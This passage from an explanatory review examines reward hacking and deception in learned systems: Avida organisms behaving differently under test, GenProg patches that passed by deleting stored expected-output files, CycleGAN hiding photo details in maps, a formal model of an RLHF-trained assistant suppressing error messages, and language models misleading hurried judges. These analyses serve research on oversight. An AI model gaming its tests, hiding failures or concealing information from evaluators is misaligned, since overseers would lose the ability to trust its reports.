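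The organisms that halted fit this definition reasonably well, if "detect" only means responding to a cue. The ones that performed tasks half the time don't fit it, because they detected nothing. Neither group resembles the AI that Bostrom describes in the passage Muehlhauser quotes, which *realizes* that good behaviour will get it released. Ofria's experiment is good evidence that a trained system can behave differently in a test, but it provides no evidence that a system would do so by reasoning about its testers.

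A commenter on Muehlhauser's post mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars run more cleanly during official tests than on the road. The people who designed the software did understand the test, but the software only had to respond to signs that a test was under way. So a learner that behaves differently under observation does not necessarily model its observer. Showing that it does takes further evidence, such as the reasoning about being graded that some language models write out.

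Selection can produce a difference between behaviour inside and outside a test only if behaviour outside the test also affects which variants spread. In Avida it did, because organisms had to pass the test and then compete for space. Another commenter quoted a DeepMind article on a small simulated environment with the same structure, where a program had to behave well in a simulation before being deployed. There too, black-box optimisers, which treat each program as a whole and keep those with the best overall results, produced behaviour resembling a treacherous turn. The robot hand's training probably offered no comparable reward for behaving differently when nobody was judging.

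### Repaired programs that passed their tests

A second set of evolved exploits comes from GenProg, the program-repair system that "fixed" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list. But Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, credit GenProg with showing that a computer could automatically produce useful patches for real programs.

Several of them appear in the slides for *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a lecture by Westley Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's developers, who presents them as lessons from the project. This is again a first-hand account and is closer to the events than the 2018 collection, but it too gives no counts.

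The empty list passed because the test checked only whether the output was in order. An early repair to a web server called nullhttpd also passed because of a gap in the tests. The server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as completed forms. GenProg's patch closed the hole by removing the POST function, and none of the five tests of normal behaviour checked whether POST still worked. When the developers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

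In another experiment, the test compared a program's output with the correct output in a stored file. According to Lehman and colleagues, many programs that were plainly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. One program had deleted the stored files when it ran, and with those files missing, the test gave full marks to that program and all its peers. This broke the test instead of exploiting a blind spot in it, because the test could detect wrong answers until the files were deleted. Preventing programs from touching the files would have helped, but adding more tests of the same kind would not have.

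Selection also had little to do with how far this exploit spread. The deletion helped every program that ran after it, so the candidate that made it gained no advantage over them, and one lucky edit was enough to spoil the results for the whole population.

Programs that slept forever are harder to classify. The developers had limited processor use to catch programs that would otherwise run endlessly. A sleeping program never finishes either, but it uses no processor time, so the limit didn't stop it. However, neither Weimer nor Lehman and colleagues state how these programs scored on the repair tests, and escaping the limit would have helped them spread only if they also scored well.

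Weimer describes a different kind of fault in tests for the programming language PHP. Two pieces of testing software interpreted the code that reports whether a program has crashed differently, so some crashes counted as passes. GenProg's repair was a program that always crashed. The evaluator received the information about the crash but misread it, so this was a bug rather than a blind spot.

Some of the other incidents on Weimer's slides look more like accidents than exploits. In one, GenProg created programs that used so much memory that the operating system sometimes shut down GenProg itself. A program gains nothing by ending the process that would have scored it, so there is no reason to think selection favoured this behaviour.

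Weimer advises people who write tests for program repair to ask whether a program that is empty, loops forever, or always crashes could pass. Asking the same question about Ofria's first filter would have shown that it let through any mutant that did nothing.

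## The image translator that hid a photograph inside a map

CycleGAN, an image translator from 2017, learned to encode the details of a photograph in a map, using a signal too faint for people to see. It did this even though its evaluators were neural networks that kept learning throughout training. The tests that Ofria's organisms and GenProg's programs got past, by contrast, stayed the same until a person rewrote them. Unlike the robot hand's hovering, CycleGAN's concealment cannot have come from human judgments, because no person scored its images during training.

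### Two demands on every map

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, a method for converting one kind of image into another without matched examples. To convert between aerial photographs and street maps, CycleGAN trains on a collection of each, with no information about which map belongs to which photograph. One network, $F$, turns photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turns maps into photographs.

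Two more networks, the *discriminators*, act as evaluators. One learns to tell real maps from maps made by $F$, and the other does the same for photographs. Meanwhile, $F$ and $G$ learn to make images that the discriminators classify as real. A generator and discriminator trained against each other form a *generative adversarial network*, the GAN in the name.

Realism isn't enough by itself, because $F$ could draw a convincing map of the wrong town. The discriminator receives the map without the photograph and would have no way to object. Zhu and colleagues therefore borrowed a check from human translators, who sometimes translate a text back into the original language to see whether it survived. For a photograph $x$ and a map $y$, the *cycle loss* is

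$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|,$$

where the bars stand for the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. Training tries to make this small, with a weight of 10, while also satisfying the discriminators. The hope was that $F$ would have to draw the right roads and buildings, since otherwise $G$ couldn't put them back.

A street map leaves out most of what is in a photograph. Two photographs that differ only in the colour of a roof should produce the same map. But $G$ returns one photograph for each map, so it must get at least one wrong. The cycle loss therefore cannot reach zero if $F$ draws only what belongs on a map.

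A made-up example shows how much cheating can reduce the error. Suppose a pixel on a roof is black (0) in half of all photographs and white (1) in the other half, and the map doesn't show which. Whatever value $G$ picks between 0 and 1, its average error is 0.5. Now let $F$ make the corresponding map pixel lighter by one brightness level out of 256 whenever the roof pixel is white. If $G$ learns to amplify that difference, its error falls to zero, and the discriminator will penalize the change only if it can detect it.

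### The evidence for a hidden signal

Zhu and colleagues had noticed that the reconstructed photographs were often close to the originals, even for maps, and reported this as an observation about image quality. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler looked into why in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017). (Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs, or passes through the training images. Then they gave it a new photograph, which $G$ could not have memorised. One white roof in it had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed plain grey there, yet the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. The same thing happened with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and with other kinds of images.

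They next looked for the missing details in the map. A standard technique for enhancing local contrast brought out a fine texture in areas that had looked empty. A real map treated the same way showed no comparable texture.

Texture alone might be a harmless flaw in the drawing, so Chu and colleagues tested whether $G$ depended on it. They added random noise $z$ to the generated maps and measured how far the reconstruction moved,

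$$V = \text{average of } \|G(F(x)+z) - G(F(x))\|,$$

over 50 photographs. Noise with a standard deviation of about 3 brightness levels in 256, which a person would not notice, already did almost as much damage as noise could do. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to make files smaller, also destroyed the reconstruction. But noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had very little effect. So most of what $G$ used was in faint, rapid variation between neighbouring pixels, and rather little was in the broad shapes that people read as a map.

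In the most direct test, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree onto a field in a photograph, ran the edited photograph through $F$, and subtracted the original map from the new one. The difference was $F$'s code for that tree. They repeated this with a tree in a different place, added both codes to the original map, and gave the result to $G$. The reconstructed photograph contained both trees. Each code spread well beyond the tree's location, so the real scheme is more complicated than the one-pixel example above. Adding a tree's code to a completely different map didn't necessarily make $G$ draw a tree.

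### How the second network came to depend on the signal

Chu and colleagues compare this to *adversarial examples*, images with small, calculated changes that make a neural network produce a badly wrong output. To make one for $G$, they chose a target photograph and an unrelated map, then repeatedly adjusted the map's pixels to bring $G$'s output closer to the target. With virtually any starting map, the finished map looked the same as before, and $G$ turned it into the target photograph.

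The cycle loss gives $F$ much the same task of finding a map that makes $G$ output a particular photograph. In an ordinary attack, the target network stays fixed or its developers train it to resist. Here, training also adjusts $G$ to reduce the cycle loss, which it can do by making $G$ respond more strongly to faint signals from $F$. Chu and colleagues, who describe $G$ as "cooperating" in the attack, found that the changes needed to make $G$ output a chosen photograph got smaller as training went on.

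Dharna and colleagues go further and call the case an example of "collusion". The word fits the result reasonably well, since the two networks share a code that their evaluators did not stop. But it suggests an agreement between two parties, whereas $F$ and $G$ are trained on a shared loss. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that $F$ followed by $G$ can be viewed as one *autoencoder*, a network that learns to squeeze an image into an intermediate form and then restore it. Every autoencoder develops a private code between its two halves, and this one is unusual only because its intermediate form also had to look like a map.

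### Concealment that no loss rewarded

The cycle loss rewards preserving the photograph's details, and the discriminator's loss rewards looking like a real map. A faint signal does well on both, whereas drawing the roof's dots visibly on the map would satisfy the first and fail the second. Neither loss has a term for what people can see. The signal was hidden from people as a by-product, because changes small enough to get past the discriminator also happened to be too small for the human eye.

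It is less clear why the discriminator did not detect the signal, since it received every pixel at full precision and a simple contrast filter was enough to expose the texture. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that its task was too hard because it never received a real map and a generated map of the same place. The cycle loss compares only the first image with the last, so it is the same whether $G$ recovered the details from the drawing or from the noise.

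CycleGAN's training exploited these weaknesses using more detailed information than the robot hand's training had. The hand's training used a score for what it did, while CycleGAN's training calculates, for each pixel of a generated map, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would improve the discriminator's rating or $G$'s reconstruction, and adjusts $F$ accordingly. UnHerd (2019) is right that no plan was needed, but it greatly understates how well informed the search was. Responding to newspaper headlines about an AI that hid data from its creators in order to cheat, it said the system had mindlessly generated a vast number of solutions and discarded the failures. Only the training procedure used the detailed information, however. When $F$ converts a photograph, it receives only the photograph, so it cannot respond to whether anybody is checking the map.

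Networks may hide information even when they could do their task without it. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another in the same pose, against the same background. Each image had exactly one correct counterpart, so the networks could in principle have produced a convincing translation and recovered the original from it without hiding anything. Yet the reconstructions were about six times as sensitive to faint noise as those from a version trained with added noise. That version also made roughly a third less error in the translation itself. This evidence is indirect, because sensitivity to noise is only a symptom of a hidden signal, but it suggests that networks can come to rely on a faint code simply because it is easier to learn than the intended translation.

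Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map a fourth channel, beside red, green and blue, to carry the leftover details openly. If secrecy really is a by-product, an open route should make it unnecessary. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system, which separates out whatever has no counterpart in the other kind of image and passes it directly to the second network. The system produced fewer false place names and tumours than its competitors. However, it also adds noise to the picture to wipe out anything hidden there, so its success doesn't settle whether the open route alone would have been enough.

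### Who was misled

The discriminators misclassified generated maps as real, but that is a goal of GAN training. In tests that Zhu and colleagues ran after training, people shown a real map and a generated one picked the generated one as real 23 per cent of the time. Fooling people was also a goal, and their answers were not used in training.

The false belief worth worrying about was some researchers' assumption that a good reconstruction was a sign of a good translation. Bashkirova and colleagues describe a system that labels the parts of a street scene. It labelled a car as part building and part tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly. Anyone relying on the reconstruction would have concluded that the system had recognised the car.

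The judges' mistake about the gripper's hand raised its reward, so training depended on their being wrong. The researchers' mistake about CycleGAN had no effect on either loss, and the hidden signal would have developed in the same way if nobody had ever looked at the maps. The paper by Chu and colleagues appeared at a 2017 NeurIPS workshop called *Machine Deception*, whose organisers defined machine deception as a capacity to manipulate people or machines into accepting false information. Under that definition, it is easier to argue that the discriminators were deceived than that the researchers were.

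### Removing the signal

Because the signal is so fragile, engineers can destroy it during training by altering each generated image before the second network receives it. Bashkirova and colleagues added random noise. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, put a noise-removing network between the two generators, because the hidden information made CycleGAN's images less useful for training other systems. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, used noise in a system that labels street scenes, and its score for overlap with the correct labels rose by 5.7 percentage points. The gain over a system with no cycle was only 4.9 points, so the cycle loss had slightly lowered the score before they added noise.

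In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) wanted artificial microscope images for training a program to find cell nuclei. CycleGAN turned masks, simple drawings of where the nuclei should be, into images. In one bad case the image showed a single nucleus, yet the second network recovered a mask with all the nuclei. The team used a *low-pass filter*, which keeps gradual changes in brightness and removes rapid ones. It removed the highest 50 per cent of frequencies only on the way to the second network, so the discriminators still judged the unfiltered image.

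They then trained a nucleus-finding program on the artificial images and tested it on real ones. With the filter, the share of its detections that were correct rose from 74.3 to 94.0 per cent. The share of real nuclei that it found fell from 63.7 to 61.1 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose from 68.6 to 74.0, and from 43.3 to 67.4 under a stricter standard for how closely a detected outline must match the real one. The noise-removing network did slightly better than the filter on the looser standard (74.7) and worse on the stricter one (62.4). On a second, more uniform set of images, where the plain CycleGAN had hidden less, the filter added only 2 points on the looser standard.

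Even with the filter, CycleGAN's images did not show every nucleus in the input masks, but the reconstructed masks now matched the images. Utz and colleagues trained their program on the reconstructed masks, so this was enough for them. Bashkirova and colleagues found something similar with maps. Adding noise nearly halved their measure of how much the reconstruction depended on hidden information, but the accuracy of the maps rose only from 0.233 to 0.242. Removing the hidden signal makes the reconstruction better evidence of what the translation contains, but the translation can still be poor.

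CycleGAN is still widely used. *An Example for Domain Adaptation Using CycleGAN* (2026), which makes fluorescence microscope images look like conventionally stained tissue, describes it as the most common choice for such work. It also notes that a newer method, Contrastive Unpaired Translation, often performs better, with fewer invented details. Wu and colleagues explain that contrastive methods replace the requirement for an exact reconstruction with a different kind of comparison. A network that never has to recover the whole photograph from the map gains much less by hiding it there.

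## The software assistant that hides error messages: a mathematical model

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF does when the person giving feedback sees only part of what happened. The paper cites the robot hand as an early case, but its main example is an assistant that installs software. The assistant types commands, and the person sees a log of the messages that come back. Adding `2>/dev/null` to a command discards its error messages, so the log doesn't show that an installation failed.

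Earlier theory assumed that the person sees everything. In that case, enough comparisons reveal the person's preferences well enough to determine the best policy. But the assumption is often false. For example, when a chatbot searches the web, users rate its answer without seeing the pages it read.

### What happened and how it looked

In the example, the assistant first installs a graphics driver, which always works and is worth 1 point to the human. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. A successful CUDA installation is worth another 10 points. A failed one subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further $r$. Lang and colleagues set $r$ to 1 in their main experiments, and the numbers below use that value unless otherwise noted.

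The assistant can therefore stop after installing the driver, try to install CUDA with errors logged, or try to install CUDA with errors hidden. A successful installation prints a message either way. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the assistant either stopped or tried, failed and hid the error. Stopping scores 1 point in total, and a hidden failure scores −5. A failure with a visible error message scores −4.

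To put this formally, the *state sequence* $\vec s$ is everything that happened on the computer, step by step, and the *observation* $\vec O(\vec s)$ is the log it produced. The *return* $G(\vec s)$ is the total value of what happened, by the human's own standards. The human sees only the log and forms a *belief* $B(\vec s' \mid \vec o)$, which is the probability they give to each possible sequence $\vec s'$ after seeing the log $\vec o$. The return as it looks to the human is the average over that belief,

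$$G_{\rm obs}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B\big(\vec s' \mid \vec O(\vec s)\big)\, G(\vec s').$$

Suppose a human who sees a silent log assigns probability $h$ to it concealing a failure. The human then estimates the log's value as $-5h + (1-h) = 1 - 6h$. At $h = 0.5$ this estimate is −2, which is 3 points too low if the assistant stopped and 3 points too high if it hid a failure.

### Why training maximises the appearance

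When the human compares two logs, the model uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as the robot hand's reward model, but with apparent returns in it. With unlimited comparisons, the training software learns exactly how often the human prefers each log to each other log. Leaving out a constant for how consistent the human is, the formula then gives

$$\log \frac{P(1 \succ 2)}{P(2 \succ 1)} = G_{\rm obs}(\vec s_1) - G_{\rm obs}(\vec s_2).$$

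The software can therefore recover every difference in apparent return. But standard RLHF assumes the human saw the whole state sequence, so it treats these as differences in true return. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true return of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\rm obs}(\pi)$ its average apparent return. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF with unlimited data favours the policy with the highest $J_{\rm obs}$ when observations are deterministic, meaning the same events always produce the same log.

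The model's assumptions favor RLHF, since real people are less consistent than the formula requires and nobody has unlimited data. The errors that remain under these assumptions come from the limits on what the human can see, as they did with the robot hand.

The assistant in this model learns to hide errors partly because nothing in the system models what its evaluator can see. Neither the policy nor the training software needs to represent the human, and the software works as if the person giving feedback could see everything.

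### Why one of two failures must appear

For any state sequence, Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\rm obs} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\rm obs}).$$

A bar over either symbol means its average over everything a policy does. The paper then compares a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$, normally a truly optimal one.

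The policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes the human overestimate more than the reference policy does, and also looks better:

$$\bar E^+(\pi) > \bar E^+(\pi_{\rm ref}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\rm obs}(\pi) > J_{\rm obs}(\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

It shows *overjustification* if it makes the human underestimate less, but is actually worse:

$$\bar E^-(\pi) < \bar E^-(\pi_{\rm ref}) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

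Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes, but spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The adviser ends up better informed about the work, but has made poor use of the hour.

Their main theorem again assumes deterministic observations. Under this assumption, a policy that looks best but is not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly optimal policy that does not look best.

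The proof is short. On any state sequence, the human either overestimates or underestimates, so $E^+ - E^-$ always equals $G_{\rm obs} - G$. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives

$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\rm obs}(\pi) - J(\pi).$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\rm obs}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal one, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, so there is more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher $J_{\rm obs}$ is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower $J$ is overjustification.

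This holds whatever the human believes, however foolish. RLHF serves only to explain why training would favour the policy that looks best. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast interview with one of the paper's authors, Filan suggested that the same trade-off should arise whenever people pick whatever looks good to them. Emmons thought the proof probably carries over, but he wanted to check it.

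The theorem doesn't apply when the optimal policy ties for best-looking. That would happen if the robot hand could grasp perfectly, because a grasp would look exactly as good as a hover. The theorem would apply if even the best possible grasping sometimes failed visibly while hovering never did. But in the invented example earlier, the hand learned to hover because hovering was easier to learn. The theorem doesn't cover that, because it compares only finished, optimal policies. Emmons told Filan that he and his colleagues had not analysed how training reaches such a policy.

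Lang and colleagues also show that a human cannot always fix the problem by giving different feedback. Their example is abstract, but it applies well to the hand. Suppose a real grasp occasionally slips and ends in a visible miss, while hovering always looks like a grasp. The hand then does best by hovering if judges score the look of a grasp above a visible miss, and by missing on purpose if they score it below, so neither way of scoring makes grasping the best option.

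### Trusting and suspicious humans

The table applies Lang and colleagues' formulas to the assistant. "Suspicion" is $h$, the probability the human assigns to a hidden failure after seeing a silent log.

| Chance that CUDA installs | What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value, suspicion 50% | Apparent value, suspicion 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
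| 50% | Installs, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Installs, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Installs, errors logged | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Installs, errors hidden | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When CUDA has a 50 per cent chance of installing, the assistant should try to install it and log any errors. A human with 50 per cent suspicion instead trains the assistant to hide the errors, because hiding them appears to be worth 4.5 points and logging them only 3.5. Hiding them is deceptive inflation, and it leads the human to overestimate the assistant's performance by an average of 1.5 points. A human with 90 per cent suspicion trains the assistant to try the installation and log any errors.

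Hiding errors only matters after a failure, when it replaces an error message with silence. The error message looks worth −4 and silence looks worth $1 - h(5+r)$, so hiding pays whenever

$$h < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$, the human must be more than 83 per cent suspicious to prevent the assistant from hiding errors. With $r = 5$, anything above 50 per cent is enough, because a human who minds concealment more gives a silent log a lower score at the same level of suspicion. Lang and colleagues checked this by training the assistant on a simulated human's choices while varying the suspicion and the penalty. The assistant switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

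More suspicion doesn't always help. When CUDA has only a 10 per cent chance of installing, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But a human with 90 per cent suspicion will think the resulting silent log probably means a hidden failure. The assistant looks better if it attempts an installation that will probably fail and shows the error, which proves that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and the human loses 3.5 points on average because of it.

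Installing with errors hidden produces either a success message or the same silent log as stopping, so it always looks better to the evaluator than stopping. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but below one third, standard RLHF cannot find the right policy, however suspicious the evaluator is.

The trusting human in the first case is also wrong about the assistant they have trained. It now tries to install CUDA every time and hides every failure, so every silent log conceals a failure, but the human believes only half of them do. If the human knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, average apparent return would equal average true return and the problem would disappear. Lang and colleagues prove this but call the case unrealistic. In practice, people give feedback while the policy is still changing. Filan pointed out that someone who expects deception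 may train an assistant that keeps showing it has hidden nothing, while someone who expects honesty may train one that deceives, so it is hard to hold a belief that will be true of the finished assistant.

### Teaching the training software what the human can see

Lang and colleagues tested whether dropping the assumption that the human sees everything would fix the problem. They used the CUDA task and a second task, in which the assistant installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, the NumPy package. By default, the NumPy installer prints only errors, so no output means either that the installation succeeded or that the assistant never ran the installer. The assistant can also turn on a long, detailed log, which the human would rather not see.

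They simulated the human's choices for all 28 pairs of distinct state sequences in each task, fitted a reward model to the exact probabilities of those choices, and computed the best policy for it. They did this both under the standard assumption that the human saw everything and with the human's exact beliefs built in. All ten runs in each setting gave the same result.

| Task and chance of success | Human's reading of a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the human's beliefs built in | True optimum |
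|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Logs errors | Stops after the driver | Stops after the driver |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure that NumPy installed | Never tries NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure that NumPy installed | Installs with a long log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

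Standard RLHF never found the true optimum, while the version with the beliefs built in found it in three of the four settings. In the third row, the human assumes that silence means success, so the assistant trained by standard RLHF gets credit for a package it never tried to install and doesn't need to suppress anything.

The failure in the first row occurs because the human's choices don't show how much the human values each kind of success separately. After a *successful* CUDA installation, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so we can infer only a weighted average of the two values from the choices. If the human thinks the two kinds of success are equally likely, adding $x$ points to a success with errors hidden and subtracting $x$ points from a success with errors logged would leave every choice unchanged. In the first row, any $x$ above half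 a point would make hiding errors the best policy, even with the human's beliefs modelled perfectly.

In general, a change $G'$ to the return is undetectable if it averages to zero under the human's belief for every possible observation,

$$\sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G'(\vec s) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \vec o.$$

Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*, counting only those that could arise by adding up rewards for individual states. The NumPy task has no ambiguity, because the software can work out the value of stopping after Python from other logs and then find the value of a quiet success by subtraction.

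Both CUDA settings have ambiguity, though, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. So "three out of four" makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since theory guarantees the right answer only in the two NumPy settings. Lang and colleagues also built an example in which some of the return functions that fit the human's choices lead to policies even worse than the policy that looks best to the human. They prove, however, that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the human's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return.

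Real people, however, do not assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people judge *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the object. They propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the human believed had happened. If a judge approves a hover after mistaking it for a grasp, and the software can account for that mistake, it can learn that grasping is good without rewarding the hover.

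A toy version of the problem has a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The hand should press the button, but the human sees the grid from one side, so pressing directly behind the button can look like pressing it. The human can sometimes see the hand pressing beside the button, and their feedback then shows how much they value that. If we also assume that the human doesn't care which way round the scene is, pressing behind the button must have the same value as pressing beside it, which determines the value of a real press. Without this symmetry assumption, some ambiguity remains.

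This work is entirely theoretical, and it leaves open how the software would get its model of the human's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models. In a simple version that Emmons described to Filan, engineers would prompt a language model to predict what a person would conclude from the visible output, then add the prediction to the record before fitting the reward. This would deliberately add a representation of the evaluator, which the robot hand's policy probably lacked. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF can go wrong when people are unsure what will happen next, as well as when they can't see what has happened.

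### Whether "deceptive" is the right word

The definition of deceptive inflation refers only to policies, their scores and the human's errors, so it applies equally to a policy that adds `2>/dev/null` out of habit and to one that works out what the human will conclude from a log with no error messages. The theorem therefore cannot distinguish behaviour that training selected from behaviour that the assistant planned.

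Emmons told Filan that this was intentional. He and his colleagues wanted a definition "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes", so that a robot could count as deceptive if it learned by trial and error to give people false beliefs that served its objective. They took the general idea from Park and colleagues, who define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

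Filan worried that the definition covers too much, because whether a policy is deceptive depends partly on how badly the human reasons. In their example, a robot opens a refrigerator door and a confused owner concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. Emmons replied that the definition works best for policies produced by optimisation. Training would favour opening the refrigerator only if doing so earned the robot more approval, and in that case he was willing to call it deception.

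This is a reasonable defence of the uses Emmons has in mind, but it depends on why the robot opens the door, which the definition leaves out. In his answer, training favoured the behaviour because it misled someone. The definition only compares two policies, so it would also cover a policy that an engineer wrote by hand without thinking of the owner.

The choice of reference policy is also a problem. Filan pointed out that an optimal assistant might happen to explain a lot to its user, and an ordinary assistant that explained less could then count as deceptive. Emmons said he and his colleagues had considered letting people choose their own reference policy, but decided it would be too easy to choose a misleading one. He also thought the theorem would no longer hold.

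Overjustification has a similar problem. In the third row of the experiments, the assistant never tries to install NumPy, and Lang and colleagues' table marks this as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, although the assistant has justified nothing. It meets the definition of overjustification because the optimal policy sometimes installs NumPy quietly and gets too little credit, while an assistant that never installs it leaves the human nothing to underestimate.

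The definitions are still useful because, in a model like this, engineers can calculate both errors without looking inside the policy. But a proof that RLHF produces "deceptive inflation" is no evidence that the trained assistant knows it has an evaluator.

### When hiding information helps the human

An assistant can also have good reasons to hide things. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied an assistant that shares the human's goals exactly, although only the human knows them in detail. They asked whether the best such assistant would ever reduce what the human can see when it could achieve the same immediate result without doing so.

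In one example from Emmons and colleagues, a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. Only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's other software. It cannot send messages and can only remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that whatever the user picks will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some situations like this, *every* optimal pair of policies for the human and the assistant requires the assistant to obstruct the human's view.

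They also give an example in which the assistant reveals errors instead of hiding them. The assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and has a 50 per cent chance of success. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. With logging off, the user should not run the experiment, and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only when it will work, and averages half a point, so an assistant that shares the user's goals turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant has no information of its own to convey and the human plays optimally, there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant never obstructs the human's view.

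Human error can also give an assistant a reason to hide information. In one example, a user must choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. In the model, people make more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. Users who see the summary value the better setting at 4, the average of 1 and 7, so they rarely choose wrongly. Users who see the manual make many more mistakes when the better setting is worth only 1. For one typical level of error, users average about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so leaving out the exact values helps them slightly.

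These results depend on what the assistant can do and what the human knows. If the assistant in the first example could tell the user which versions are compatible, it would not need to remove any. A user who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal solution always avoids obstruction if one judges the assistant's whole policy in this way, rather than each action separately. But that solution may require the human to follow an unnatural code, such as choosing one of two computers only to signal a preference about something else.

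They use the word "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, although with more uncertainty. "Interference" seems too mild for one of their examples, in which a user is choosing between two computers that both lack a strong graphics processor. The assistant makes one computer appear to have such a processor so that it can learn which type the user prefers and choose better for them later. A user who didn't know the policy would believe something false. Yet if Lang and colleagues' definition were applied here, with this optimal assistant as its own reference policy, the false display could never count as deceptive inflation.

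## Language models that convinced hurried judges, and the dispute over why

The mathematical model of the software assistant used a simulated human whose mistakes the researchers had specified in advance. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for a similar effect in real people. They trained language models with RLHF and paid people to judge the models' answers under a time limit. The training made the models better at convincing the judges but hardly more accurate.

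The study appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and described the result as something that "naturally emerges" from standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the conference's blog track. They found that in the reading task, the training code had left out most of the text a model would need to answer correctly. They doubt that ordinary RLHF would have produced these models, though they don't deny that the models misled the judges.

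### The tasks, the rewards and the judges

In the reading task, a model received a long passage and a question about it with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues paired that answer with the wrong answer that had received the most votes, so guessing would be right half the time.

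The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. Each problem had an average of 34 official tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters each. For reading, Wen and colleagues took Llama-2-7B and first taught it to imitate example answers and arguments. For programming, they took DeepSeek-Coder-7B and taught it to imitate the reference solutions. They then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

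- a reward model for the reading task, fitted to people's judgments of answers and arguments like these
- a general reward model, also for the reading task, fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies
- for programming, a simple check that gave 1 to a program that passed the two easiest official tests and 0 to any other.

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people check code. People wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. The two-test check for programs imitates this fairly well. Its results correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one judge and another, while the full set of official tests correlated at only 0.49.

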